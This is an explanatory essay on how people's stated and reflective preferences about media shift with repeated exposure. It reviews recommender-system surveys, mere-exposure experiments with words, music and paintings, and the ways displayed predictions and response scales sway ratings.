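# How stated and reflective preferences about content change with repeated exposure

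## Content preferences and the ways of asking about them

A content preference is a person's liking for one piece of media over another, or for more of one kind and less of another. Social media platforms estimate these preferences to rank feeds, the lists of posts or videos that users scroll through, with software called recommender systems. Most recommender systems rely on revealed preferences, which the operator infers from behaviour such as clicks, watch time or purchases. Several large platforms also collect stated preferences, which people report in surveys or star ratings. Some researchers would rather rank feeds by reflective preferences, which people report after taking time to consider what they value.

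Ranking content by people's answers about what they want to see helps only if those answers contain information about them. But the answers could be influenced by the weeks or years people have spent looking at what the platform chose for them, and by the question the platform wrote.

### Why a platform would ask

Ranking content by predicted clicks and watch time keeps people on a platform. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarise a day-long workshop of staff from seven large platforms and several academics. They cite experiments from 2020 in which Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed. Their time on Facebook fell by 20% and on Instagram by 10% over three months.

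Time spent is weak evidence of approval, though. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer of behaviour cannot, without further assumptions, recover both what a person wants and how rationally they pursue it. An hour of late-night videos is equally consistent with loving the videos and with being unable to put the phone down.

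YouTube says it learned in 2011 that people often clicked on videos and did not watch them, so in 2012 it added watch time to the ranking and saw an immediate 20% drop in views. But viewers regretted some of what they watched, so the company began surveying them, asking them to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime".

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports interviews with 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The interviews give some idea of how users see this gap, but they cannot show how common it is because the researchers had screened out the four respondents who did not have it.

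People also know things about their own taste that their clicks do not record. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared guesses by members of MovieLens, a film-rating site, about how much they would like films they had not seen with the ratings they later gave. The guesses correlated 0.69 with the later ratings, against 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders the researchers trained. The comparison covers only 551 guesses, because members ignored 98.8% of the 3.0 million prompts and most guesses had no later rating. It also compares one stated preference with another, so it does not show whether the ratings themselves were a good guide to what people valued.

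### The ways of asking

Elicitation is the procedure for asking about a preference, including the wording, the scale, the timing and whatever is on display. The most common procedure on feeds is the item-level survey, a short question about one post, shown in the feed itself. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers the options satisfied, dissatisfied and uncertain (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). At Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three other wordings in *Retentive Relevance*. They asked some users whether a video was worth their time, others how far it matched their interests, and others how likely they were to come back for more like it. Within a content category, users' average answers about coming back correlated 0.63 with their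 answers on worth and 0.58 with those on interest. The questions overlap only partly, so a platform's choice of question affects what it counts as a preference.

A star rating gives a person's overall opinion as a single number, usually after viewing. In a regret report, people look back on a video or a session and say whether they wish they had spent the time differently. In a stated valuation, they say how much they would pay to keep a service, or how much they would need to receive to give it up for a month.

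A considered judgment is an evaluation that a person gives after reasoning, information or discussion. It takes more effort to collect and does not always produce a better feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people were interviewed in detail about their preferences and approved the resulting written specifications, but they did not prefer the feeds built from them. This was partly because the interview showed what they cared about but not which of those things mattered most. Surveys of personal values have a similar weakness, because what people want in a feed may not match the values they hold, as *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) acknowledges.

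### The ranking loop

A platform that uses survey answers to rank videos repeats a cycle in which the recommender selects videos, the person watches or skips them, and the platform surveys a small sample of viewings. Li and colleagues report that Kuaishou's questionnaire appears on about 0.5% of video views and fewer than 2% of those get a click, so there is less than one answer per 10,000 views. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched seven seconds or half the video, so it never surveys people who skip at once. By contrast, the Meta survey could follow any recommended video, including skipped ones.

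Because almost nobody answers these surveys, engineers train a model on the few answers they get to predict what everyone else would have said. Bakhshi and colleagues count the top two points of the five-point scale as a yes and the bottom two as a no, and discard the middle. Their model then estimates the probability of a yes from the content, the person's past behaviour and other predictions about what the person will do. The video moves up in the ranking if the probability exceeds 0.76 and down if it is below 0.38. The new ranking determines what people see next, some of them get another survey, and the cycle repeats. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar system based on the question about interests.

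Cunningham and colleagues report on a workshop attended by seven platforms, five of which already used item-level surveys. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, so the ranking uses a rough estimate of what people would say that relies heavily on their behaviour.

YouTube checks its model by holding back some survey responses from training and comparing them with the model's predictions. This is a sound test of how well the model predicts answers, but it cannot show whether the feed changed those answers, because the held-back responses come from people who have been watching the same feed. The Meta experiment lasted 14 days and left the question of how preferences shift over time to future work.

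### The shaping problem

A system meant to serve a person's preferences also changes them through what it shows. This difficulty is the shaping problem, and Franklin and colleagues set out a framework for it. They define preference broadly, as any mental process, reflective or automatic, that produces liking or disliking. In their framework, people choose what they like and also come to like what they have been choosing, so preference and behaviour cause each other. The surroundings in which people choose, which behavioural scientists call choice architecture, affect both, and a feed is a clear example.

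When a recommender's predictions improve, the data can be ambiguous about why. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, describe three possible explanations. The system may have learned about its users, the users may have changed, or the system may have taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. There is no independent record of people's preferences to check against, which is why *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) tested its method in simulation. Because a platform learns about taste by recommending things, *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) treats observation as a cause of change in its mathematical model of preferences.

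Such a change is not necessarily bad. People take courses, read critics and follow friends' suggestions partly because they hope to like new things, so Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation.

### Four effects of exposure and of questions

The mere-exposure effect is a change in liking that comes from repeated presentation alone, without reward or new information. A shopper who hears the same song in the supermarket every week may come to enjoy it, even though nothing good has happened while it played.

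Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus as the stimulus repeats. People who move next to a railway line, for example, stop noticing the trains. When the response is emotional, psychologists call this desensitization. Repetition in a feed could therefore make people's answers about content more favorable or more muted, and people may also tire of the repetition. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* reports that viewers tell YouTube in surveys that they see the same recommendation too often.

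Framing and anchoring effects arise when someone asks a question. A framing effect is a change in an answer caused by how the question or the options are presented. Shoppers think better of minced beef when it is labelled "80% lean" than when it is labelled "20% fat". Workshop participants often found that people gave very different answers when asked whether they liked a post and whether it was good for the world, although these are arguably two different questions rather than two frames for the same question.

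Anchoring is the tendency of a displayed or suggested number to shift a later numerical answer towards it, as when a flea-market seller's opening price raises the buyer's offer. Anchoring can also affect ratings, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people's ratings moved towards a predicted rating shown on the screen.

### Three explanations for a changed answer

Some notation keeps these influences apart. Let $A_t$ be the answer a person gives at time $t$, $P_t$ their present preference, $Q_t$ the question with everything on display around it, and $\varepsilon_t$ noise, such as mood or a slip of the thumb. Let $E_{t-1}$ stand for what the platform has shown them up to then. Then

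$$A_t = f(P_t, Q_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

$$P_t = g(P_{t-1}, E_{t-1})$$

The function $f$ describes how a person turns a liking into an answer, and $g$ describes how exposure turns an old preference into a new one. Chen and colleagues write a film rating in a related way, as the sum of the film's general appeal, the member's generosity with stars, the match between film and member, and noise. Their formula has no term for the question and holds the match fixed over time. This suits a study of prediction, but a study of how exposure shapes preferences has to let both the question and the match vary.

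A person's preference for a particular item depends on what they believe it contains and how much they value that kind of content. Exposure can change the belief, the valuation, or both, and any of these changes can alter the person's answer.

The person may have learned something about the content that changed their beliefs but not their values. Chen and colleagues describe a field experiment on MovieLens that found such an effect. Recommendations changed members' beliefs about films they hadn't seen, which in turn changed what they watched.

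The measurement may have changed, usually because $Q_t$ is new, with different wording or a number on the screen. But $f$ can also drift. After a month of dull videos, a person may give four stars to a video they would once have given three, even though they like it no more than before.

Another possibility is a preference shift, a lasting change in what the person values. A change in liking that disappears after a few weeks without the content is a passing state.

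### One rise, three readings

Suppose a platform picks 1,000 users at random and puts a woodworking channel in their feeds for eight weeks. Another 1,000 users never see it. Over that period, the first group's average answer to "Was this video worth your time?" rises from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. (The figures are invented.) During the same weeks, the platform also redesigns the survey card to show other viewers' average score, which is 4.3.

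The analyst first has to make sure that the same people are answering about comparable videos. If the recommender stopped showing the channel to people who disliked it, the average would rise without anyone changing their mind.

The rise still fits all three explanations. Viewers may have found out that the slow videos end with a repair they can do at home. Seeing the 4.3 on the card may have led them to give higher answers. Or they may have come to care about hand-tool craft. Three further observations, all using the old survey card, would distinguish between these explanations. The table shows the result to expect from each observation if one explanation accounts for the whole rise.

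| Extra observation | Learning | Measurement | Preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular viewers answer on the old card | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Newcomers read an accurate description of the channel, watch one video and answer | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| After a month's break, both groups rate unfamiliar woodworking videos whose contents they know | No gap | No gap | Regular viewers score higher |

Real results would be mixed. If regular viewers gave 3.6 on the old card, the new card would account for 0.2 of the 0.6 rise. If newcomers with the description gave 3.5, learning would account for another 0.3, and the last 0.1 might be a preference shift. This calculation assumes that the parts don't affect one another. It probably also overstates the shift, because a written description cannot convey everything people learn from eight weeks of watching. The hardest of these distinctions is between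 learning that one enjoys something and coming to enjoy it, and a survey score alone cannot show which happened.

### Where reflection comes in

Asking people to slow down and think changes $Q_t$, but the answer still depends on their present preference $P_t$, including whatever exposure has done to it. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser extension that prompts people to reflect while they scroll through YouTube Shorts, then adjusts the feed to the preferences they write down. The paper illustrates this with an imagined user who asks for science facts. Reviewing what the system has found for her, she notices many humanities clips, realises that she enjoys history too, and adds it to her list. She did reflect, but on material the feed had supplied, so she may have discovered an old taste or acquired a new one.

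Reflective answers may be more stable than quick ones. Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences, the preferences people have about their own preferences, change less than everyday wants do. In their example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. They allow that a recommender could also change meta-preferences, but say that nobody knows how easily. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as approval from the standpoint of the preferences a person has at the end of the process, so the process may already have changed the person who gives the approval. Experiments have to establish whether slower, more reflective answers change less with exposure than quick ones do.

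## Repeated pictures and music: how liking ratings change

Experimenters can test whether exposure changes a stated preference by showing or playing something to people a fixed number of times and then asking what they think of it. Psychologists have run hundreds of these experiments since the 1960s. Most use material that people have no opinion about yet, such as unfamiliar words or tunes, so that differences in the ratings reflect how many times people saw or heard it.

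### Zajonc's words and characters

The modern work began with *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1968), which compared how often the names of things appear in print with how much students liked those things. For countries, cities, trees, fruits, vegetables and flowers, the rank correlations ran from 0.81 to 0.89. These correlations don't show whether exposure causes liking or liking causes exposure. People may like roses because they see so many, or growers may plant more of them because they are popular. A platform's records have the same ambiguity, because a recommender shows people more of whatever it predicts they will like.

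Zajonc therefore controlled the exposure himself. He tested 72 people one at a time, showing them seven-letter words that meant nothing to them, each on a card for about two seconds. The experimenter read each word aloud and the participant repeated it. There were 12 words, and each participant saw two of them once, two twice, two 5 times, two 10 times, two 25 times and two not at all. Zajonc rotated the words across participants so that each word was used equally often at every count. He then told participants that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess, on a scale from 0 to 6, how good or bad each word's meaning was.

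The guesses became more favourable with more presentations. All 12 words scored higher after 5, 10 or 25 presentations than after 0, 1 or 2, which would happen about once in 4,000 times if exposure made no difference. Practice might have made the words easier to say, so Zajonc repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters that participants only looked at. Ratings rose for all but one of the characters.

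A guess about what a word means is not quite a report of liking it, though many later experiments asked about liking directly.

The ratings rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of presentations. If $R(n)$ is the average rating after $n$ presentations, then

$$R(n) = a + b\ln n$$

and ten further presentations add $b\ln(1 + 10/n)$. For a word seen once before, that is about $2.4b$. For a word seen 1,000 times, it is about $0.01b$. Zajonc used this reasoning to explain why two other researchers, Amster and Glasman, had found no effect from repeating ordinary English words. If the same rule applied to feeds, a few weeks of exposure would change a person's opinion of a new kind of video far more than their opinion of one they had watched for years. But Zajonc tested nothing beyond 25 presentations, and a logarithm never turns down.

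### Liking that rises and then falls

Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of 208 experiments found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, so exposure accounted for about 7% of the variation in ratings. *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure* (Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner, 2004) reports that he found a stronger effect for complex material than for simple material, and when some time passed between the exposure and the rating. Gains often levelled off after about ten presentations.

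In 2017 Montoya, Horton and colleagues pooled 268 curves from 81 articles to estimate how liking changes with repeated exposure. They found that liking tended to rise and then fall, like an upside-down U. This pattern held for every kind of visual material they examined, but not for sounds.

The two-factor model of Berlyne and Stang predicts that liking will eventually fall. According to the model, people are slightly wary of anything new, and their wariness fades as they meet it again and nothing bad happens. Boredom builds up at the same time and eventually outweighs the gain in liking. How soon this happens varies a great deal. Szpunar and colleagues describe a 1972 experiment by Zajonc and others in which liking for reproductions of artworks rose up to five presentations and then fell steadily. The same team found no fall when they used nonsense syllables and photographs of men.

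People often tire of hit songs, so we would expect boredom to affect how much they like music. Szpunar and colleagues tested this in three experiments, using material that resembled real music to different degrees. In the experiment with the least musical material, 50 undergraduates heard sequences of five to nine piano tones that belonged to no familiar scale. Each student heard two sequences 4 times, two 16 times and two 64 times. Thirty of the students had to count the tones, so they listened closely. The other 20 heard the tones quietly in one ear while following a Stephen King story in the other and pressing buttons whenever the narrator said "the" or "and".

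The students who counted tones learned to recognise the sequences almost perfectly, but their average liking for them stayed between 3.72 and 3.85 on a seven-point scale. Among the students following the story, liking rose with the number of presentations.

Attentive listeners' liking for the most realistic music rose at first and then fell with repeated exposure. Inattentive listeners' liking rose with exposure in all three experiments, and it rose more steeply for more realistic music.

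This result is an exception to the pattern that Montoya and colleagues later found for sounds, though the two may be compatible. Szpunar and colleagues counted about 20 earlier studies of repeated music, and most had used small or moderate numbers of presentations. Studies that stop before listeners get bored record only the rising part of the curve. Averaging many studies can also hide a fall in liking that appears only when people listen closely to real music. One experiment with students is not enough to establish the general shape of the curve for music, but it shows that liking for sounds can fall with repetition.

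When a platform asks users about repeated content, their answers may therefore depend on how closely they paid attention to it. Someone who half-hears the same backing track while cooking could keep liking it more after an attentive viewer has tired of it.

### Why repetition raises liking

Psychologists disagree about why liking rises with repetition. One family of theories attributes the rise to fluency, the ease with which people take something in. Repetition makes an item easier to process, and people either enjoy that ease or mistake it for liking. If they mistake it, they should be able to correct the mistake once they remember having seen the item before. Szpunar and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment by Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc that fits this idea. Participants saw polygons five times each, for a thousandth of a second at a time. Later they preferred the polygons they had seen to new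 ones 60% of the time, although they could not tell which ones they had seen. But *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure* (Mrkva and Van Boven, 2020) reports that more recent experiments have found the effect to be smaller or absent when people are unaware of the exposure.

Zajonc's own explanation was that wariness fades, which is also part of the two-factor model. Mrkva and Van Boven propose a third mechanism, salience, meaning how much an item stands out from those around it. In their first experiment, 100 American adults watched slideshows of Chinese characters, Turkish words and pieces of an abstract painting. Some items appeared nine times, some three times and some not at all. Each appearance lasted one second. The table gives the average ratings.

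| Rating | Not shown | Shown 3 times | Shown 9 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking (−3 to 3) | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Distance of the liking rating from neutral (0 to 3) | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Emotional intensity (1 to 9) | 3.08 | 3.64 | 3.86 |
| How much the item stood out (1 to 7) | 2.87 | 3.91 | 4.38 |

Nine presentations raised liking by 0.58 points, about a tenth of the scale. They also made the items feel more intense, although repetition might be expected to desensitize people. Participants also reported how easy each item was to process and how uneasy it made them. In a statistical model that included salience, ease and unease together, salience accounted for about three times as much of the rise in liking as either of the other two. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes one thing at a time, because the model relies on people's own reports of why an item might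 appeal to them.

The theories differ on whether the other items in the slideshow matter. If repetition works by making an item easier to process or making it seem safe, nine presentations should have about the same effect whatever else is shown. If it works by making the item stand out, nine presentations should have a larger effect when the other items are shown once than when they are shown 27 times.

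Mrkva and Van Boven first checked older studies to see whether people's liking for an item depended on how often other items appeared. In those studies, people had rated Chinese characters shown nine times on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.77 when other characters in the slideshow appeared three times, 0.20 when others appeared 81 times and −0.02 when others appeared 243 times. Those studies also differed in other ways, so they ran a controlled test. One group saw items 1, 3 and 9 times, and another saw them 9, 18 and 27 times. Items shown nine times received higher liking ratings in the first group, where the other items had appeared less often. The absolute number of presentations had no significant effect.

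This favours the salience explanation, though Mrkva and Van Boven claim only that salience explains part of the effect. Bornstein's results also fit, since he found a moderate effect when people saw several items in a session and none when they saw only one. The 2017 pooled analysis fits less well, because liking rose and then fell in both kinds of session, and an item shown alone should not need repetition to stand out.

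The meaning of a higher rating also depends on the mechanism behind it. If people mistake ease of processing for liking, they may rate an item higher without preferring it more. If they have stopped being wary, they have learned that the item is harmless. If an item stands out only because of its surroundings, its advantage could disappear when those change. None of these amounts to a preference shift, and researchers cannot tell from a rating taken minutes after a slideshow whether one has occurred.

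Repeated exposure does not always increase liking. *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often* (Young, 2022) reports four experiments by Chow and colleagues, each with 50 younger and 50 older adults. Participants saw 24 faces, some more often than others. Five to ten minutes later, they rated how much they would like each of those people and 24 new ones. Repetition made no difference to the ratings, and the researchers described this as substantial evidence against an effect in every experiment. Both age groups did prefer younger faces, so the procedure could detect a difference in liking.

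People may be reluctant to say they dislike a stranger from a photograph alone, which would hide small changes in liking. The original effect may also have been overestimated, as early findings often are. Salience doesn't obviously explain the result, because each participant saw some faces more often than others, and the frequent ones should have stood out.

### Impressionist paintings in a lecture hall

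Words and polygons are very different from the things people have taste in. In *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and mere exposure* (2003), James Cutting, a psychologist at Cornell University, asked whether familiarity helps to keep famous paintings famous. He assembled 66 pairs of Impressionist works, matching each pair by artist, approximate period, style and subject. To estimate how often people might have seen each picture, he and an assistant counted 4,232 reproductions of them in 980 books from the university's libraries.

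Adults tended to prefer the picture that appeared in more books, choosing it 57% of the time in the 51 pairs that Cutting had in colour. They recognised fewer than 3% of the pictures, so they were not simply choosing works they knew to be famous. Children's choices showed no relation to the book counts. Exposure could explain these results, but it is also possible that publishers reproduce better paintings and adults can tell which those are.

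Cutting designed his final study to separate these explanations. At the start of 21 lectures in an introductory course on perception, he showed students a dozen or so of the paintings for about two seconds each, without comment. Over the term, the less published picture in each pair appeared four times and the more published one once. In a later class, 116 students saw each pair side by side for about six seconds and marked the picture they liked better.

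The later group of viewers chose the more published picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% for a similar group two years earlier. That picture's share was lower in 41 of the 50 pairs and the same in one. Viewers were not randomly assigned to the groups, so a difference in taste could explain the result, but the later group would have to like the better-known picture less in most of the pairs.

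This study is particularly useful for studying lasting change because the students were tested 12 to 84 days after they saw a painting, and the effect was still present. However, their choice between two pictures doesn't show whether they valued the repeated one more or found it easier to look at.

A few seconds of exposure in a lecture roughly cancelled the advantage of the better-known pictures without reversing it. The change was about the same for pictures that appeared in many books (9.0 percentage points) as for those that appeared in few (9.2). Under Zajonc's logarithmic relationship, the change should be smaller for pictures people have already seen often. But most of the students had probably seen few of the paintings, regardless of how many library books included them.

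### Does a second look reveal bad art?

Cutting concluded that preferences of this kind come from exposure alone, inside and outside the classroom. Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013), four philosophers of art, disagreed. In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, they summarise their experiment with paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected 19th-century English artist, and Thomas Kinkade, an American painter whom critics have mocked for kitsch. After repeated exposure, people liked Kinkade's paintings less but did not like Millais's any less.

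In *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, the University of Leeds quotes Matthew Kieran, one of the researchers, as saying that liking for Millais went up. He and his colleagues make a weaker claim in their own summary. Meskin is also cautious in *Bad Art*, writing that exposure to bad art "may decrease" liking for it.

Meskin and colleagues infer that the effect of exposure depends on artistic value. A painting of a glowing cottage may look charming at first, but by the fifth viewing the viewer may have noticed that the light makes no sense and the charm is formulaic. If so, repetition gives people information about the picture, and their later answer is better than their first. In the terms used for the woodworking channel, this would be learning and wouldn't require a change in values.

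The Kinkade result is evidence against the idea that repetition makes people like everything more, but it is much weaker evidence that repetition reveals quality. It compares only two painters, who differ in period, colour and subject as well as in reputation. Kinkade's pictures might also become boring sooner because they are easy to take in or resemble one another. In the 1972 experiment with art reproductions, liking declined after five presentations, even though the experiment did not compare good art with bad.

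Salience could also make liking fall. Mrkva and Van Boven argue that repetition makes people's evaluations both more extreme and more positive. When people already dislike something, these two effects oppose each other, and liking falls if the first is stronger. They cite the Kinkade study as part of the evidence that exposure increases liking less for negative material than for neutral or positive material. To test their explanation against the philosophers', researchers would need to know whether people disliked the paintings at first sight. If viewers initially liked the paintings and then came to like them less, greater extremity alone could not explain the change.

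The choice of pictures can also make the reasoning circular. Meskin and colleagues suggest that repeated viewing could serve as a rough test of whether a work is bad. They considered using Armen Eloyan's paintings in a follow-up experiment because a critic had called his work crude, but dropped the paintings after coming to like them. If researchers use only bad art that does not grow on them, their selection partly determines the result. This doesn't undermine the original experiment, since the anecdote concerns only the follow-up, but it shows why someone other than the researchers should decide in advance which works are good. A convincing test would use many artists, with independent ratings of quality, and match the good and bad works on initial liking and complexity.

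The findings of the two art studies can both be right. Cutting compared works by the same eminent artist, which probably differed little in quality, and found that familiarity could affect which work people preferred. Meskin and colleagues chose artists whose reputations were far apart. People might notice large differences in quality but still be swayed by repetition when the differences are slight. Cutting accepts that quality could matter alongside exposure, though he prefers the simpler explanation of exposure alone. Neither study asked people to reflect on their choices or give reasons for them, so both concern taste in serious art more than considered judgment about it.

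### From slides to feeds

A feed rarely shows someone the same item nine times. It more often repeats a joke format, a presenter or a genre of cookery video, with something new each time. Some items, such as songs and advertisements, do repeat exactly, and the laboratory results are a better guide to these. For other content, the results are useful only if liking carries over from things people have seen to similar things they haven't.

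This work offers only limited evidence that liking spreads from repeated items to new ones. Szpunar and colleagues cite experiments by Zajonc and others in which exposure improved people's mood and their feelings towards items they had not seen before. But the experimenters showed the original items too briefly for anyone to notice them, whereas people do notice the videos in their feeds.

Boredom also works differently when each exposure is a new instance. Viewers may tire of a cookery series more slowly than of a single song because each episode has a different recipe, or they may tire of the whole series once they see the pattern. Experiments that repeat an identical stimulus cannot show which is more likely. They also leave out most of what matters in a feed, because participants look at every slide, learn nothing from it and cannot skip it, whereas viewers of a video may be amused or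 informed, and can leave. *Mere* exposure by definition excludes reward and new information, so most of a feed's effect on liking comes from something else.

The finding about relative exposure may still transfer to feeds, since a recommender controls the mix of what people see. If someone doubles their time on an app and the mix stays the same, no type of content stands out more than before. If the recommender instead raises woodworking from one video in fifty to one in five, woodworking stands out more even if the time spent stays the same. On the salience account, the second change should raise liking more. If the platform then surveyed viewers about woodworking, their ratings could be higher partly because it had shown them more of it, and the platform could mistake those ratings for evidence that showing more had been the right decision.

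## Ratings and in-feed surveys: effects of the display and the question

A platform can influence people's answers through the way it displays a question, as well as through the feed. Film sites have long shown members a predicted rating beside the stars they click, and the platform chooses how many options a survey card offers and how to label them. Experimenters can change these details but keep the film or video the same, so that any difference in the answers comes from $Q_t$, the question and everything displayed around it.

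### Films rated beside a prediction

In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley and colleagues (2003) tested how displayed predictions affect members' ratings on MovieLens, a film-rating site. In one experiment, members re-rated films while seeing a number that the site presented as its prediction. The number was the member's own earlier rating, which the researchers had raised or lowered by one point for some films. Members tended to change their ratings towards the altered number. innovations-report's *Good ratings gone bad*, a press release about the research, adds that some ratings changed from negative to positive or the reverse.

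In another experiment, members rated films they had not rated before. Some saw predicted ratings that the researchers had skewed upwards or downwards, while a control group saw the site's real predictions. Members rated towards the prediction they saw, whether or not it was skewed.

People who saw inaccurate predictions were less satisfied with the system, and Cosley and colleagues concluded that users can detect manipulation. But the ratings still moved towards the skewed predictions. A person may sense that a site's predictions are poor without knowing how far any one of them has influenced their own rating. The researchers advised designers to let people rate without seeing a prediction.

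The re-rating experiment does not show what the number influenced. Someone who saw a film three years ago may remember it only vaguely, and could reasonably treat the site's number as a clue to what they thought at the time. Researchers have to control the viewing to find out whether a number also affects people who have just watched something.

### How much ratings vary on their own

People's ratings also change when nobody is trying to influence them. According to lecture slides from the University of Michigan (2009), MovieLens members who re-rated a film gave the same rating about 60% of the time.

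Suppose that all of those changes were by one star, with half of them upwards and half downwards. (The real changes were probably more varied.) The average change would be zero and the standard deviation would be $\sqrt{0.4}$, or about 0.63 stars. If $n$ people each re-rate one film, the standard error of their average change is

$$\frac{0.63}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A change of a third of a star in one person's rating could easily be noise, but the same change in the average of 400 people's ratings would be unmistakable, because the standard error is about 0.03 stars. Collecting more ratings reduces the noise because random changes cancel out across people, but it doesn't reduce the effect of a displayed number that shifts everyone's ratings in the same direction.

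The slides also report that members were more consistent when they saw an accurate prediction. If the display reminds people of their previous answer, they may repeat it without thinking about the film again, so greater consistency does not necessarily mean better data.

### A sitcom with an invented score

In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011) measured how displayed numbers affected people who had just watched or read something for the first time.

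In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from one to five stars, with half stars allowed. Before rating it, most of them read a message saying that a recommender system had predicted they would give it 1.5 stars, or 4.5 stars. The researchers had invented both numbers. Some people read the message before the episode and others after it. Another group read a version before the episode that described the system as in early development and its prediction as tentative. A control group saw no number and gave the episode an average of 3.22 stars.

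In the second experiment, a real recommender system predicted how much each of 197 people would like a show they had not seen, based on their ratings of other shows. The researchers then displayed the prediction unaltered, raised or lowered it by 1.5 points, or hid it. In the third experiment, 61 people rated 50 jokes and then read 40 more with predictions beside them. The researchers had altered 30 of these predictions by up to 1.5 points in either direction.

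The table compares the lowest and highest displayed numbers, which were three points apart in every experiment. It gives the average rating for the sitcom. For the other shows and the jokes, it gives the average difference between a person's rating and the system's original prediction.

| Material and display | Low number | High number | Difference | Movement per displayed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
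| Sitcom, number shown before viewing | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Sitcom, number shown after viewing | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Sitcom, number described as tentative | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Various television shows | −0.12 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Jokes | −0.53 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.35 |

The second row is the most informative about what changed. A number shown after the credits cannot affect how funny the episode seemed while people watched it, yet it moved the ratings by 0.55 points. It might have altered their memory of the episode, but the simplest explanation is that they took the number into account when choosing how many stars to give. In the terms used for the woodworking channel, this is a change in measurement that doesn't require a change in taste.

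The effect was somewhat larger when people saw the number before viewing (0.70 versus 0.55), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Expectations may also have affected the viewing itself, by an amount too small for an experiment of this size to detect.

In the joke experiment, ratings moved roughly in proportion to the alteration, by about 0.35 points for each point. The journal version of the research, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), also describes the effect as continuous and linear, so even a small distortion in a prediction shifts the rating slightly. The correlation between a person's ratings and the alterations averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, although chance would produce some of that spread with so few jokes per person.

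Adomavicius and colleagues also conclude that people are influenced less by a system they think is unreliable, but the sitcom experiment supports this only weakly. The confident prediction had a statistically significant effect and the tentative one did not. However, the two effects differed by 0.45 points, and the published averages and standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.35 for that difference, so chance could easily have produced it. If the conclusion is right, it would count against the idea that a number can sway people's judgments regardless of where it comes from. Some earlier anchoring research supports that idea. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people's estimates of the number of African countries in the United Nations moved towards a number from a wheel of fortune.

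People gave all these ratings soon after they saw the number, so the experiments don't show whether it would still affect their opinion a month later. In other research, though, arbitrary numbers have also affected later valuations.

A platform that displays its predictions could also overestimate how accurate they are. If people rate towards a prediction, their ratings will seem to confirm it, and the platform will then use those ratings to make further predictions. Adomavicius and colleagues warn of this loop, but their data show little sign of it when the displayed predictions were unaltered. In the television experiment, the gap between ratings and predictions had a standard deviation of 0.96 when people saw the unaltered prediction and 0.94 when they saw none. For jokes, the figures were 0.97 and 1.07. Displaying unaltered predictions may bring ratings slightly closer to them, but the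 main danger in these experiments came from predictions that were consistently too high or too low.

### What a response scale tells people

A number can influence an answer without looking like a recommendation. In *Response Scales*, Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985) asked 132 German adults how much television they watched each day. One group chose from six options ranging from up to half an hour to more than two and a half hours, while the other chose from six options ranging from up to two and a half hours to more than four and a half.

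In the group with the lower scale, 16% reported watching more than two and a half hours of television a day, compared with 38% in the group with the higher scale. The researchers had assigned the scales at random, so there is no reason to think the second group watched more.

Most people don't keep count of how much they watch, so they use the scale to help them estimate it. They assume that the question's author knows roughly how much people watch and has put ordinary amounts in the middle and unusual amounts at the ends. Someone who thinks of themselves as an average viewer will then choose an option near the middle, which is between one and two hours on the lower scale and between three and four on the higher one.

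The scale also affected how people judged their own lives. On the lower scale, a person who watched two hours a day had to tick a box near the top, which implied that they watched more than most people. Those who had used that scale said television played a more important part in their leisure time. In a second experiment, people who had used the lower scale were less satisfied with the variety of their leisure activities. People had inferred from the scale how much viewing was normal and then used that standard to answer a different question.

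Satisfaction surveys don't list hours, so they give people less information of this kind. In their last experiment, Cosley and colleagues had MovieLens members re-rate films on three different scales. The ratings were fairly consistent across scales, except that a scale offering only "like" and "dislike" produced more positive ratings. That scale has no middle option, so people with a lukewarm opinion may choose "like". A platform that replaced five stars with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down could therefore record higher approval of the same videos.

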